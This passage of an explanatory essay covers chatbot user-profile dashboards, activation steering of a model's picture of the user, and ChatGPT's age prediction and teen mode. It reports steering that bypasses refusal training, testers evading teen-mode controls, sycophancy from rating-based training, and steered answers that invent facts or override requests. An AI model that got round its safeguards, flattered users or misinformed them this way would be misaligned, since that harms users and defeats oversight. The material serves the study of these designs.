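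The effect appeared only when the label fit the person's past behaviour at least moderately well, and targeting by age or gender alone did not produce it. By analogy, a display that reads "female, adult" probably won't change anyone's self-image, but one that reads "anxious about money" might. The analogy is imperfect because an advert only implies its label, while a chatbot profile states it outright. But if it holds, some readings would become truer because people had seen them, and this would look like accuracy in a later check against the users' own descriptions.

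### How a display can change behaviour

The display affects the model's answers most directly by changing what the user writes next. Suppose the woman who wrote that she owned no dresses sees "male, some schooling" and replies that she is a woman finishing a doctorate. Her reply changes the model's activations, which changes the reading and probably the outfit advice too, although the weights stay the same.

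Often the display is meant to make users react to it, but their reactions also change the kind of text the probe has to read. The probe was trained on role-played conversations in which nobody was reacting to a dashboard. Real users can learn which phrases move the bar and start writing to move it. Because the probe is sensitive to wording, a blunt "I'm a woman" may change its reading more than it changes the chatbot's answers. The user would then see a corrected display and wrongly assume that the advice had been corrected too.

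There is some evidence that people do rewrite what they type. One TalkTuner participant said the dashboard "makes me analyze how I was speaking." *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) added a privacy panel to a chatbot, and seven participants said they became more cautious about what they typed. One had begun "removing or faking such data". In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), 14 people reviewed the memories ChatGPT had saved about them. They found the memories mostly accurate, though sometimes outdated, and some said they might share more selectively in future.

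These are all self-reports of what people did or might do. Karny and colleagues counted actual revisions and found no difference, although their participants were designing a character and had only ten minutes to chat. A better test would randomly assign users to see true readings, made-up readings or none, and compare their messages and the model's revealed beliefs across the groups. The made-up readings would separate the effect of an informative display from the effect of feeling watched.

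Such a test would have to keep the chatbot's memory the same in every group, because memory can change what people reveal even when they see no profile. In a pilot for *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), researchers switched a chatbot's access to earlier sessions on and off in blocks of five sessions. They could infer more new attributes about every participant during the blocks with memory on. This suggests that using a profile without showing it leads people to reveal more, even though the privacy studies suggest that seeing a profile makes them guarded.

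Showing users the profile can also change the model's behaviour by changing its weights. Users will correct the profile, complain about it, or give low ratings to replies that come with an unflattering one. If the developer later trains on those corrections and ratings, the user model could become more accurate, or the model's activations could come to produce inoffensive readings. Suppose that users rate the reply and the display together, and that "low education" annoys them. Training would then favour whatever avoids that reading, whether or not the model drops the guess, and the developer would be training against the probe without having decided to.

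This risk is inferred rather than shown by experiment, but the conditions for it exist. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user turns that setting off. The page does not describe training on reactions to a displayed profile.

Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, recalled on social media in 2025 that the developers of a chatbot's memory feature first planned to let users see and edit their profiles. People reacted so badly to lines such as "has narcissistic tendencies" that the developers hid the profiles. In the longer version quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a sycophant because users couldn’t handle the truth about themselves*, Parakhin added that this was why the model then got a round of "extreme sycophancy" training on human ratings, which turning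 memory off did not undo. If he is right, some users' reactions to their profiles changed the chatbot for everybody. But this is one person's recollection, and it isn't clear which product he meant. Willison (2025), who quotes the first part on his blog, takes it to be Bing, and The Decoder takes it to be ChatGPT.

A developer can largely close this route by training on neither profile corrections nor ratings given while a profile was on screen, but then loses some useful feedback about wrong guesses.

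### Choices in designing the display

A percentage lets the user see a guess form and waver, which was much of the point of Viégas and Wattenberg's proposal. But users will take "80% male" to mean that such readings are right eight times in ten, which is justified only if someone has checked the probe on real conversations. Showing "unknown" is more honest when the evidence is weak, but it can also mislead. In the small replication described earlier, the probes leaned heavily towards "male" even without a clue to gender. Hiding this behind "unknown" would suggest that the chatbot was assuming nothing. "No clues yet, answers assume a man" would be better, if the answers really do assume it.

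Monteiro and colleagues also recommend showing the messages behind each inference, which helped their participants tell whether an inference misread something they had written or was made up. Their tool kept links to the source messages. A probe doesn't, but a developer could delete one message at a time and measure how much the probe's reading changes.

Choosing which attributes to show is harder. Participants in the TalkTuner study asked for finer categories, including non-binary gender and ethnicity. Chatbots also store much more intimate things. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), an analysis of ChatGPT's memories, gives the example of an entry about a user's fear of failure in major career decisions. People are most likely to resent inferences like this, and the advertising research suggests they are also most likely to be influenced by them. That is a reason to leave them off the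 main display, but a developer who hides whatever upsets people will hide some of the most damaging guesses. A sensible rule would be to show by default the attributes that demonstrably change the chatbot's answers, and to keep psychological ones a click away, with the evidence attached, so that users see them only if they choose to.

ChatGPT shows users its profile of them on request. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of a new memory system, describes a background process that builds the profile from past chats and a summary page where users can read and correct it. Showing the profile only on request avoids constantly displaying labels to users or anyone looking over their shoulder. According to OpenAI's help page, the summary may omit details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary". It also covers only what the memory system has written down, so the model may have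 guessed a user's age from their last three messages even if their summary page is empty.

The main weakness of a page on request is that users must know it exists and suspect an error before they look. Of the 20 participants in *Biased or Personalized?*, only 12 were familiar with features such as ChatGPT's memory or its temporary chats. An exchange rate in the wrong currency may prompt a user to check the page, but someone who gets a less detailed answer because the chatbot has inferred that they have little schooling has no similar reason to look. An always-visible panel would reveal that inference, but it would cause more discomfort and require more writing for the display. A compromise is to keep the full profile on request and put a short notice beside a reply when an inferred attribute has substantially changed it. To detect this, the software would have to generate the reply again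 under a different assumption about the user and compare the two. That makes answers slower and more expensive, so it may be worth doing only for medical, legal or financial questions, where an unnoticed wrong guess harms the user most.

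## Letting users change the picture

TalkTuner lets users fix an attribute at 100% or 0% by clicking an arrow beside it. Users rated their wish to use these arrows at 6.00 on a seven-point scale, almost as high as their wish to see the readings.

### What the click does

The click steers the model by replacing the activations h at a layer with

h' = h + N·v

where v is the direction for the value the user has chosen. Chen and colleagues do this at layers 20 to 29 of LLaMa2Chat-13B, which has 40 layers, with a strength of N = 8. A chatbot writes one token at a time, so the software repeats the change at the newest token until the reply is complete. Because each layer adds to a running list, the push from layer 20 is still there when layer 21 gets its own. If the ten directions are similar, the total push can approach 80.

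The formula adds a fixed amount to the attribute and doesn't set it to a fixed value, even if the button's label suggests it does. Suppose one click raises the z inside a probe's sigmoid by 4. A user who starts at z = −1 goes from 27% to 95%, but one who starts at z = −5 goes from under 1% to 27%. So "100%" on a pinned bar is best understood as the user's instruction, since nobody has measured whether the model now holds the belief.

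The team compared the directions from their reading probes with those from their control probes, which they trained without the added sentence about the user. For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event or which laptop to buy. They generated two answers to each question, steered towards opposite values of the attribute, and asked GPT-4 which was more targeted at, for example, a female user. They counted steering as successful if GPT-4 matched each answer to the value it was steered towards.

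| Attribute | Values compared | Control probes | Reading probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Older adult, adolescent | 100% | 90% |
| Gender | Female, male | 93% | 80% |
| Education | College, some schooling | 100% | 87% |
| Socioeconomic status | High, low | 97% | 93% |

The control probes succeeded on 117 of the 120 questions and the reading probes on 105, a gap too large to put down to chance. But the reading probes were slightly better at reading all four attributes. The best direction for telling users apart is evidently not the best one for changing how the model treats them. Chen and colleagues suggest that moving along a reading probe's direction takes the activations outside the range the model normally produces, while moving a suitable distance along the control probe's direction keeps them inside it. The answers also differed in style. When asked about cars for an upper-class user,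 the model steered with the reading probe recommended luxury brands but kept its usual greeting. When steered with the control probe, it opened with "Good day to you, sir/madam!"

### What the judge could and could not see

These results are good evidence that the directions affect the answers, since a judge that guessed would be right only half the time. They are weaker evidence that the controls work as a user would want. Thirty questions is a small sample, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of about 90%. The questions were also chosen because their answers were likely to vary. And the test compared only one pair of values for each attribute, so it doesn't show whether a user can pin "adult" or "middle".

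GPT-4 had to choose one of the two answers and never saw an unsteered one, so a pair could pass even if steering changed only one answer, or only that answer's tone. GPT-4 could also recognize the answer meant for a woman only by what it associates with women, so a more stereotyped answer was more likely to pass.

The judge also did not check whether the answers were true. One education question asked for an explanation of the central dogma of molecular biology, which describes how information passes from DNA to RNA to proteins. When steered towards "some schooling", the chatbot called DNA "a special book" and compared the process to a game of telephone. It then said that a new cell uses the RNA to copy itself, and that this copy is called a protein. This is wrong, and the answer for a college graduate did not contain the mistake. The pair still counted as a success, as did every other education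 pair.

### What else changed

Some of the side effects would have been hard to predict. In one test question, a user in Los Angeles asked for the best way to get to Hawaii. The chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights without steering, but said there were no direct flights when steered towards low socioeconomic status. In the user study, a participant who had asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary set his status towards "low" and got an eight-day one. Another participant noticed that answers became much shorter when she changed the education or status setting.

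A traveller on a tight budget may well want to hear about the cheaper connecting flight first, but telling them that the direct one doesn't exist is false and takes away a choice. The eight-day trip overrides the user's explicit request. In both cases the control worked as labelled, so a user who truthfully set it to "low" would have no reason to suspect the answer. Chen and colleagues report these as individual cases, so there is no estimate of how common they are.

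The education setting could also make the chatbot answer as if the user were a child. Asked to explain supply and demand to someone with "some schooling", it added smiling emojis and discussed how many kids want to buy a new toy. That may be because "some schooling" in the training conversations meant any schooling before high school, and many people with that level of education are children. A 50-year-old who left school at 14 could set their education correctly and still get an answer written for a child.

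### Entangled attributes

The toy-shop economics looks like a case of *entanglement*, in which changing one attribute also changes another. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), two features can change independently only if their directions are at right angles. In a well-known example from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent single words, taking "doctor", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives something close to "nurse", because the gender direction overlaps with the directions for professions.

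The *cosine* of the angle between two directions measures their overlap. It is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. Suppose the income direction u and the education direction e both have length one, and their cosine is 0.4. A user raises their income setting, and the software adds 8u. The activations move 8 along income and also 8 × 0.4 = 3.2 along education, which the user did not change.

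The usual repair is to remove the shared part from the income direction before steering:

1. Subtract the overlap, which gives u − 0.4e. This is at right angles to e.
2. Its length is √(1 − 0.4²) ≈ 0.917, so divide by 0.917 to bring it back to length one.
3. Add 8 times the result. The activations now move 0 along education and 8 × 0.917 ≈ 7.3 along income.

Losing 0.7 of the intended 8 is a small loss, but the loss grows quickly with the overlap. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026), which proposes a more general version of this repair, shows a correlation of 0.87 between two traits, coordination and power. At a cosine of 0.87, the same three steps would leave only about 3.9 of the 8, and the software would have to push about twice as hard to compensate.

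A cosine of 0.4 is realistic. *ORBIT* (2026) measured 0.46 between the directions for casual and empathetic tone in one layer of a model, and −0.45 between those for concise and expert tone. The negative value means that asking for concise answers makes them less expert. If a user sets several attributes at once, directions like these can cancel or amplify each other when the software adds them. TalkTuner lets users pin all four of its attributes, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the model represents the attributes independently.

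Even when two directions are at right angles, steering along one can still affect the behaviour linked to the other. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) steered three language models towards each of 67 behaviours and recorded what happened to the others. The similarity between two directions explained at most 23% of the effect that steering one behaviour had on another. One likely reason is that later layers can combine features in ways that the angle at a single layer doesn't capture. The repair above guarantees only that the education reading doesn't change at that layer, so a developer still has to check the model's answers. The same paper found that other methods could forecast many of the side effects before any steering took place.

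An entangled change isn't always clearly a mistake. Income and education are correlated, so a person who learned that a stranger was rich might reasonably raise their guess about the stranger's education. But someone who corrects one line of a dashboard has just seen the other lines and left them alone, so the software should probably treat those as confirmed.

### A changed reading with unchanged answers

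A control can also fail in the opposite way, by changing the display but little else. Choi and colleagues had this problem when they tried to steer the language model through their decoders, which were copies of the model that they had trained to answer questions about activations.

Their method uses the decoder, rather than a fixed direction, to change the model's activations. Suppose a model has inferred that the user lives in Switzerland, and the researchers want it to assume Lebanon. They write ten questions about the user with answers that fit Lebanon, then adjust the activations in 20 small steps, each of which makes the decoder more likely to give those answers. They put the adjusted activations back into the language model and check its revealed belief, for example by having it fill in a biography box for the user.

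Two decoders read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B about equally well, one from a single middle layer and the other from all the layers. When the researchers steered through the single-layer decoder, its reading switched to the new value, but the model's behaviour changed much less. Steering through the all-layer decoder did change the behaviour for most pairs of values, though the decoder's reading still flipped almost at once while the model's answers changed gradually. A third decoder, which read a different set of numbers from every layer, also read well but was no better at control than the single-layer one.

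A dashboard built on the single-layer decoder would show the user changing from Swiss to Lebanese while the chatbot kept giving advice for Switzerland.

A further experiment suggests that the fault lay in how the researchers used the decoder. They found small sets of 8 to 26 neurons that pushed the model towards France, India or South Korea, and turned these up directly. The model's answers changed, and the single-layer decoder tracked them about as well as the all-layer one. Its readings were therefore informative when the researchers changed the answers by other means, but misleading when they adjusted the activations to get a particular reading from it. This is an example of Goodhart's law within a single conversation, without any training of the language model.

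The tests used at most ten synthetic user descriptions for each pair of values, so they show that this failure can happen but give little evidence of how often it does. Checking for it takes little compute. After a user changes a setting, the software can ask the steered model a revealed-belief question in the background and show the change as successful only if the answer fits. Running the same probe again would not verify the change, because steering along a probe's own direction necessarily moves its reading.

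### Correcting a stereotype

The most sympathetic use of these controls is to stop a chatbot from stereotyping a user. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested this on three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Simulated users either stated an attribute in their first message or gave no personal information, then talked for six rounds about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some of these topics were stereotypically linked to a group. For example, one user says he is a man and then asks about clothing design.

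Even after users stated their gender, probes showed Llama 3.1 8B assigning them a different one in up to 38.6% of such conversations. The researchers also asked the models for things like a story about the user's favourite hobby, and counted the answers that portrayed only a person of the stated gender. For men who had talked about stereotypically female topics, Gemma 2 9B portrayed only a man in about 46% of answers. Steering towards "male" raised this to 81%, and the answers that portrayed only a woman fell from 8.6% to none. For women who had discussed stereotypically male topics, steering OLMo 2 7B raised the share of answers that portrayed only a woman from 26% to 92%.

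The method made results worse for some groups. When the team steered Llama towards "Hispanic" for users who had said they were Hispanic, the share of answers reflecting that identity fell by 9 to 14 percentage points. For non-binary users of the same model, it fell by almost 8 points. The model may have a poorer representation of these groups to steer towards, and a dashboard that worked well for men and women could fail them without anyone noticing.

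Many people would rather tell the chatbot to assume nothing. The researchers tried this too, by steering the model's picture of users who had given no personal details towards a "no information" value. This reduced gendered answers a little in Gemma, but it often backfired elsewhere. After conversations full of stereotypically Hispanic topics, Llama's answers referred to the user as Hispanic 42% of the time with steering and 34% without. For stereotypically Black topics, steering raised the share of OLMo's answers that referred to the user as Black from about 33% to 44%.

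A probable reason is that the probe learned "no information" from bare greetings, in which the user says only that they have some questions, so its direction points towards conversations like those. Adding it does not remove what the model has inferred from six rounds of conversation about food and hobbies. Whatever the cause, adding a direction is a poor way to build an "assume nothing" button, which is probably the least objectionable control.

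Neplenbroek and colleagues also show that pushing too hard garbles the text. They chose N = 200 for Gemma, and the stories increasingly reflected the user's stated gender up to that strength. At 500 the text began to break down, with phrases such as "working son", and at a still higher setting the model repeated one garbled clause until it reached its length limit. TalkTuner used N = 8, which shows that strengths don't carry over from one model or set of probes to another.

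### The cost to general ability

Well before the text breaks down, steering can make a model worse at unrelated tasks. Researchers usually check this with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25%. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) found that scores inevitably fall as the push grows. How much they fall at useful strengths varies a great deal:

- *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered 11 models on moral values. Within the range of strengths used for its main results, none lost more than 2.25 points.
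- *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared methods on Llama-3.3-70B. When they steered towards honesty, the gentlest stayed within about 3 points of the unsteered score and another lost about 16. A third fell below 25% at high strengths in one of the tests.

The method that lost 16 points was meant to intervene only when the model's activations fell on the wrong side of a boundary. Ordinary, harmless text also fell on that side, so the method intervened far too often. A dashboard could have a similar problem if it steers every answer when only a few depend on the attribute. If someone pinned "older adult" for exercise advice, the model would be steered the same way when they asked for help with a spreadsheet.

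The most useful measure is the accuracy lost at the steering strength a user needs. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) plots this loss against how strongly the intended concept appears in the text. None of these measurements concerns a model's picture of the user, where a drop in accuracy could have two causes. Steering might damage the model's calculations, or the model might be giving worse answers to the kind of person it now assumes, as older models did for users with little schooling. Adding a random direction of the same length would help tell these causes apart, because it does similar damage without suggesting a different user.

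### Sliders and typed corrections

A user can also correct the chatbot by typing "I'm a woman" or "I can afford a direct flight". Five of the TalkTuner participants compared the two methods without being asked and preferred the buttons, mainly because they would not have to keep typing the same details.

Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025) made the comparison directly in *Steerable Chatbots*. Fourteen people rated their own preferences, then planned gifts, trips, meals and restaurant visits with four versions of a chatbot that ran on Gemma 2 9B. One version took only typed requests. The other three also steered the model along a preference, such as budget versus luxury, and differed in how they set the strength of the steering. The researchers scored each reply by whether it read more like reviews of, for example, cheap places or expensive ones.

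| Version | Match between replies and the user's preference (correlation) | Match between replies and the steering strength (correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Typing only | 0.03 | No steering |
| Slider | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Choosing between sample answers first | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Strength learned from the user's messages | 0.14 | 0.40 |

The slider is the best evidence that steering works, because the steering strength was related to the replies and, through them, to what people wanted. The version with sample answers matched people's preferences even better, but steering can hardly be the reason, since its strength had almost no relation to the replies. One participant in that version made choices that set the chatbot firmly to "budget", then asked it for diamond studs. His typed requests probably account for much of the match with his preferences.

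People rated the slider about as satisfying as typing, despite its better matching. Only the version with sample answers scored significantly higher for satisfaction. Bo and colleagues also report that people clearly preferred their favourite steered version to plain typing, but the researchers identified the favourite by its high ratings, which biases the comparison in its favour. Everyone also used the typing-only version first, when they were newest to the task.

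These sliders let people set what they wanted directly. With TalkTuner's buttons, they set who they are, and the model has to infer what such a person would want. That extra inference led to the missing flights and the toys. A woman in the TalkTuner study who got better answers as a "male" user was sad that "the settings to get a better answer didn't actually match my profile". A slider for the amount of detail would have given her those answers without her having to set her gender to male.

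Outside personalization, neither prompting nor steering is always better. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) compared instructions in the prompt with plain vector addition across nine models. On a combined score out of 100, prompting did much better for humour (83.9 against 61.5), the two were about level for a formal tone (99.2 against 98.2), and steering did better for an informal one (48.1 against 41.5). In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering and prompting were about equal at giving a model a personality trait (90.8 against 87.9), but steering was much worse at making it imitate a public figure (51.4 against 89.1). The paper's explanation is that steering can strengthen a tendency the model already has but struggles to add knowledge or a complex identity. If that holds for users, a direction may be good enough for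 "older adult" but not for "retired nurse who has just moved to Spain and still works two days a week", which a sentence can easily convey.

Part of the difference between prompting and steering is how they act on the network. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats a prompt as a kind of steering whose effect one can find by subtracting the model's activations without the instruction from its activations with it. That effect can differ from token to token, depending on what the model is writing, while the simplest form of steering adds the same vector at every token.

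One advantage of the constant push is that it doesn't fade. Chen and colleagues point out that chatbots can lose track of what a user told them early on, and the stereotype experiments show later topics overriding a stated gender. But those experiments put the statement at the very beginning, so they don't show that steering works better than a correction typed just before the question. Steering also keeps personal details out of the chat history, although a company that saves the setting still holds the same information.

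A persistent setting can work against users who change their minds. In a separate experiment, Bo and colleagues tested whether typing a preference for cheap or luxurious options changed the answers of five steered models. It changed them significantly in only one, Gemma 2 9B, so they chose that model for the user study. With the other four, a user who had pinned "luxury" last week might find that asking for something affordable made little difference.

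A model also processes a typed correction as ordinary input, which training may have taught it to doubt or refuse. Steering can bypass this training. In the nine-model comparison, prompting scored 8.4 at getting models to comply with requests they would normally refuse, while plain vector addition scored 77.7. A button that steers the model therefore gives the public more power than a text box, even if both have the same label.

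For most corrections, a button could insert a visible sentence into the conversation, such as "The user has said she is a woman." The user can read, qualify or delete the sentence, and this method works even when the developer can't access the model's activations. Steering would then be a fallback for when a revealed-belief question shows that the sentence has not worked. To find out how often that happens, someone would need to run the same conversations with a fresh typed correction, with steering and with both, then compare the revealed beliefs, the accuracy of the answers and any unintended changes to other attributes.

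## Users who set the picture to gain something

Four of the 19 people in the TalkTuner study got better or fuller answers after setting their gender to male. One of them, the woman who was sad that the better settings didn't match her profile, said her usual answers felt as if they had "an extra filter" over them. The other three got longer and more detailed replies, and when one of them switched to "female", the new answer had "a bit less specificity". These are impressions from a few conversations. Chen and colleagues did not score the quality of the answers under each setting, so the study can't show how large the difference is or how many requests it affects.

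All four gained something from the setting, and at least one did so by giving a false answer about herself. A woman who claims to be a man to get a detailed exercise plan is working around a fault in the chatbot. It would be odd to call that cheating, since nobody would defend a rule that only men may have such a plan.

A 14-year-old who sets "adult" to get sexual roleplay makes the same kind of false statement as a woman who sets "man" to get the travel advice given to men, but age is a legitimate reason to restrict sexual roleplay. A practical test of a restriction is whether the developer would be willing to publish it. A developer would publish a rule limiting sexual roleplay to adults, but not one limiting travel advice to men.

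Some cases are harder to judge, such as when someone claims to be a nurse and asks how much of a medicine is fatal. A developer could defend a rule that only clinicians get a full answer, but much of the same information is in textbooks that anyone can buy. Using one setting to control both tone and permissions also creates a problem. A 15-year-old might set "adult" to escape bad tailoring, such as a chatbot explaining inflation with toys and emojis, but the same setting might also unlock violent roleplay.

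A false setting is a poor remedy even when the user is justified in choosing it. A woman who chooses "male" to get more detailed answers gets answers meant for a man, which may suit her worse in other ways, and women who never try the setting still get the less detailed ones. A developer who sees many women choosing "male" should treat it as a sign of a bug to fix.

### What a false setting costs

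Economists and computer scientists study this behaviour as *strategic classification*. In the basic model, from *Strategic Classification* (2015) by Hardt and colleagues, a "Jury" publishes a rule f that decides how to treat people, and a "Contestant" responds to it. A person whose true features are x can present different features, x', at a cost c(x, x'). They choose the x' that maximises

f(x') − c(x, x')

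The first term is what a person gets from the presentation, and the second is what they give up to make it. A person therefore misrepresents themselves only if the gain, f(x') − f(x), is larger than what they give up. By assumption, they don't misrepresent themselves if the two are equal.

For a chatbot, x could be how a 15-year-old normally writes and x' could be a convincing imitation of an adult. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adult treatment is worth 1 to this user and teen treatment is worth 0. If keeping up an adult style for weeks takes 1.5 of effort on the same scale, it isn't worth doing. A friend's advice on which topics to avoid might reduce the effort to 0.7, which would make it worthwhile. Pressing a button marked "adult" takes perhaps 0.01, so almost anyone who wants adult treatment will press it.

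The Jury can respond by making its rule stricter, but this also makes it harder for qualified people to pass. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives an example in which everyone with a score of 50 or more is qualified. Suppose people can raise their score by up to two points. With the bar at 50, unqualified people who score 48 or 49 will get in. Moving the bar to 52 keeps them out, but people who score 50 or 51 must then raise their scores to get in, even though they are already qualified. Related work calls this burden on qualified people the *social burden*.

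That burden may not fall evenly. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) extends the model to two groups, one of which finds it harder to raise its scores. In the example, suppose a second group can raise its scores by only one point. A bar of 52 shuts out its qualified members who score 50. A bar of 51 would be right for them but would admit unqualified people from the first group who score 49, so no single bar is right for both groups. With age checks, the people who find it harder to prove their age include adults who have no identity document and adults who don't want to send a company a picture of their face.

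Keeping the rule secret is an obvious defence. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) drops the assumption that people know the rule exactly, so they have to estimate it from the examples they can observe. Secrecy makes imitation harder, but it can also hurt honest people. If the secret passing score is 52, a qualified person who scores 50 and believes that is enough won't try to raise their score and will be turned away.

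A dashboard gradually reveals how the model forms its picture of a user, because each change in the reading gives the user another example of how the rule works. This makes it easier for users to present themselves falsely, even if they can't edit the picture directly. A display that shows only a broad category, and rarely changes it, reveals much less.

### Age estimation in ChatGPT

Age is the clearest real case, because chatbot companies restrict what minors can get. Yuan, Guerard and Lepori (2024) found in *Who's asking?* that a model's picture of the user significantly affects whether it will disclose harmful content.

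OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) ranks teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom where the three conflict. The company began rolling out its age-prediction system in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from the age of the account, the hours when it is used, patterns of use over time and the age the user gave. If the model isn't confident, the account gets the safer settings. Biometric Update compares the system to YouTube's.

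Since August 2026, ChatGPT has automatically put users into a separate teen mode if they give an age between 13 and 17 or the system estimates that they are under 18 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, reported that OpenAI expected to complete the worldwide roll-out within two weeks. The mode limits graphic violence, sexual or romantic roleplay and content that promotes unhealthy dieting, among other things. Some teenagers will want to avoid these limits, and adults placed in the mode by mistake have good reason to object.

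OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page, describes a setting that lets users see, but not change, whether ChatGPT is treating their account as under 18 or as 18 and over. The setting doesn't show a percentage or let users edit their date of birth. An adult who disagrees has to verify their age through Persona, an outside company that asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. Once someone has verified their age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on that account.

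In January, OpenAI promised that people wrongly placed in the under-18 experience would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. However, its help page says that only adults whom a new estimate has moved into teen mode can verify at any time, and others have to check whether their account offers the option. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who got stuck in teen mode after the January launch and saw the age check as an invasion of privacy. These complaints don't show how many adults the system misclassifies.

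### How well it works

OpenAI gives no error rate in its January or August announcements or on the help page. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the system at times classed about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so at that rate the system would have treated about 12 million of them as adults. The figure predates teen mode, and OpenAI may have improved the system since. It also leaves out adults classed as minors. A system can miss very few minors by flagging many adults, so 12% can't be judged good or bad without the error rate for adults.

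For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), the Youth AI Safety Institute tried to trigger the system. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates media for families, and takes funding from philanthropy and industry, including some of the companies whose products it tests. Its testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and then used them as young teenagers might. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. They asked about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and some said they were 13. None of the accounts moved to teen mode.

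ChatGPT's replies nevertheless identified the user as a minor, and some correctly gave the age as 13. The service evidently had two pictures of the same person, because the account system, which controls the protections, still classed the user as an adult. The Youth AI Safety Institute points out that a parent who reads such a reply might wrongly conclude that the protections are on.

The test doesn't give an error rate. It covered a handful of new accounts for one week, and OpenAI's system relies partly on how long an account has existed and how its use develops, so the system may well do better with a real teenager over several months. But the test does show how easy it was to pass as an adult. Testers only had to enter a false birth date at sign-up. None of them had to prove their age, and they made no effort to sound older.

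Other protections were just as easy to avoid. Parents can set Study Hours, during which the software starts new chats in a tutoring mode by putting "@study" at the start of each message. When testers deleted the prefix, ChatGPT completed every assignment they gave it. Quiet Hours, which shut the app down at set times, stopped working if the teenager changed the time zone on their device. These testers were looking for weaknesses, so their success is weak evidence of how many teenagers have found the same tricks.

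Surveys suggest that many children get past age limits. The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, yet the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or AI companion. Some may have lied about their age, and others may have used a parent's account or a service without an age limit. Built In's *Can ChatGPT Guess Your Age?* argues that young people quickly learn to imitate adult language, and that a child using a shared family computer can inherit an adult's profile without trying. Both claims are plausible, but the article offers them as opinion. When the teen mode launched, Torney and Radesky wrote in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that nobody outside OpenAI knew how well it could detect teenagers who give a false age.

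### An invented example

The effect of letting users change the estimate of their age depends on how many minors and how many adults do so. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a chatbot has 100 users who are minors and 900 who are adults. A detector flags 80 of the minors and 90 of the adults as under 18, so it misses 20 minors and wrongly restricts 90 adults. Even though the detector catches 80% of minors and is wrong about only 10% of adults, more than half of the 170 people it flags are adults, because adults far outnumber minors.

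Now the developer shows everyone their result and adds a button to correct it. Half of the flagged minors and nine in ten of the flagged adults press the button, and the system then treats them as adults. Missed minors rise from 20 to 60, and wrongly restricted adults fall from 90 to 9.

Suppose instead that the button leads to an identity check. Two of the flagged minors get through, perhaps because they look older in a selfie. Of the 90 adults, 54 complete the check and the rest give up or refuse.

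| What a flagged user can do | Minors missed | Adults wrongly restricted | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 90 | 110 |
| Correct the result with a click | 60 | 9 | 69 |
| Correct it by proving their age | 22 | 36 | 58 |

The one-click button cuts total errors by more than a third. It stops 81 adults from being wrongly restricted, but it lets 40 more minors through. The button is worth having only if missing a minor is less than about twice as bad as restricting an adult (81/40 ≈ 2). A company that puts teen safety ahead of freedom presumably thinks missing a minor is worse than that, so it should reject the button.

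The button would also make some common measures look better. The share of people in teen mode who are minors would rise from 47% (80 of 170) to 82% (40 of 49), and adults would complain less. A developer who watched only these two measures would conclude that the detector had improved, even though it would protect half as many minors as before.

Corrections are also risky as training data. In the example, 121 people click to say they are adults, and 40 of them, about a third, are minors. A detector trained on those corrections would learn to associate these minors' behaviour with adults, and might miss similar minors who never clicked.

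The identity check makes the fewest total errors with these numbers, but they depend on assumptions I chose about who completes it. If only 10 of the 90 adults were willing to send a selfie, 80 would stay restricted. The 54 adults who do comply also give up some privacy, which the table leaves out. Like the qualified people with scores of 50 and 51, they have to prove something that was already true.

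### Editable, read-only or verified

Users should be free to choose any value for attributes that should affect only style or relevance, such as gender in clothing advice or education in an explanation, because a false value harms no one else.

If an attribute decides what users can access, letting them change it freely defeats its purpose. The system can instead make the attribute read-only or let users correct it with proof. With a read-only display, a restricted adult can see why their answers have changed but has no way to lift the restriction. ChatGPT lets users see their age category but requires a check through Persona to change it. This seems right for age, provided that everyone the system restricts can use the check. It would be excessive for most other attributes. Few people would upload a nursing licence to ask about a medicine, and a company that collected such documents would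 hold far more sensitive information than the original guess.

Users can safely switch to teen mode without proof of age, because hardly anyone gains by pretending to be younger and getting more restrictions. They should have to verify their age only to leave teen mode. OpenAI already accepts a stated age of 13 to 17 without proof.

The same reasoning applies when a user wants to erase safety-relevant information. In one of the institute's tests on a teen account, a tester described three days without sleep and hearing voices, then wrote that it had all been a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from memory, though it also recommended speaking to an adult. People should normally be able to delete what a chatbot has stored about them. But someone in a crisis may want to hide it, and a developer could delete the information while still having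 the chatbot take extra care for some time.

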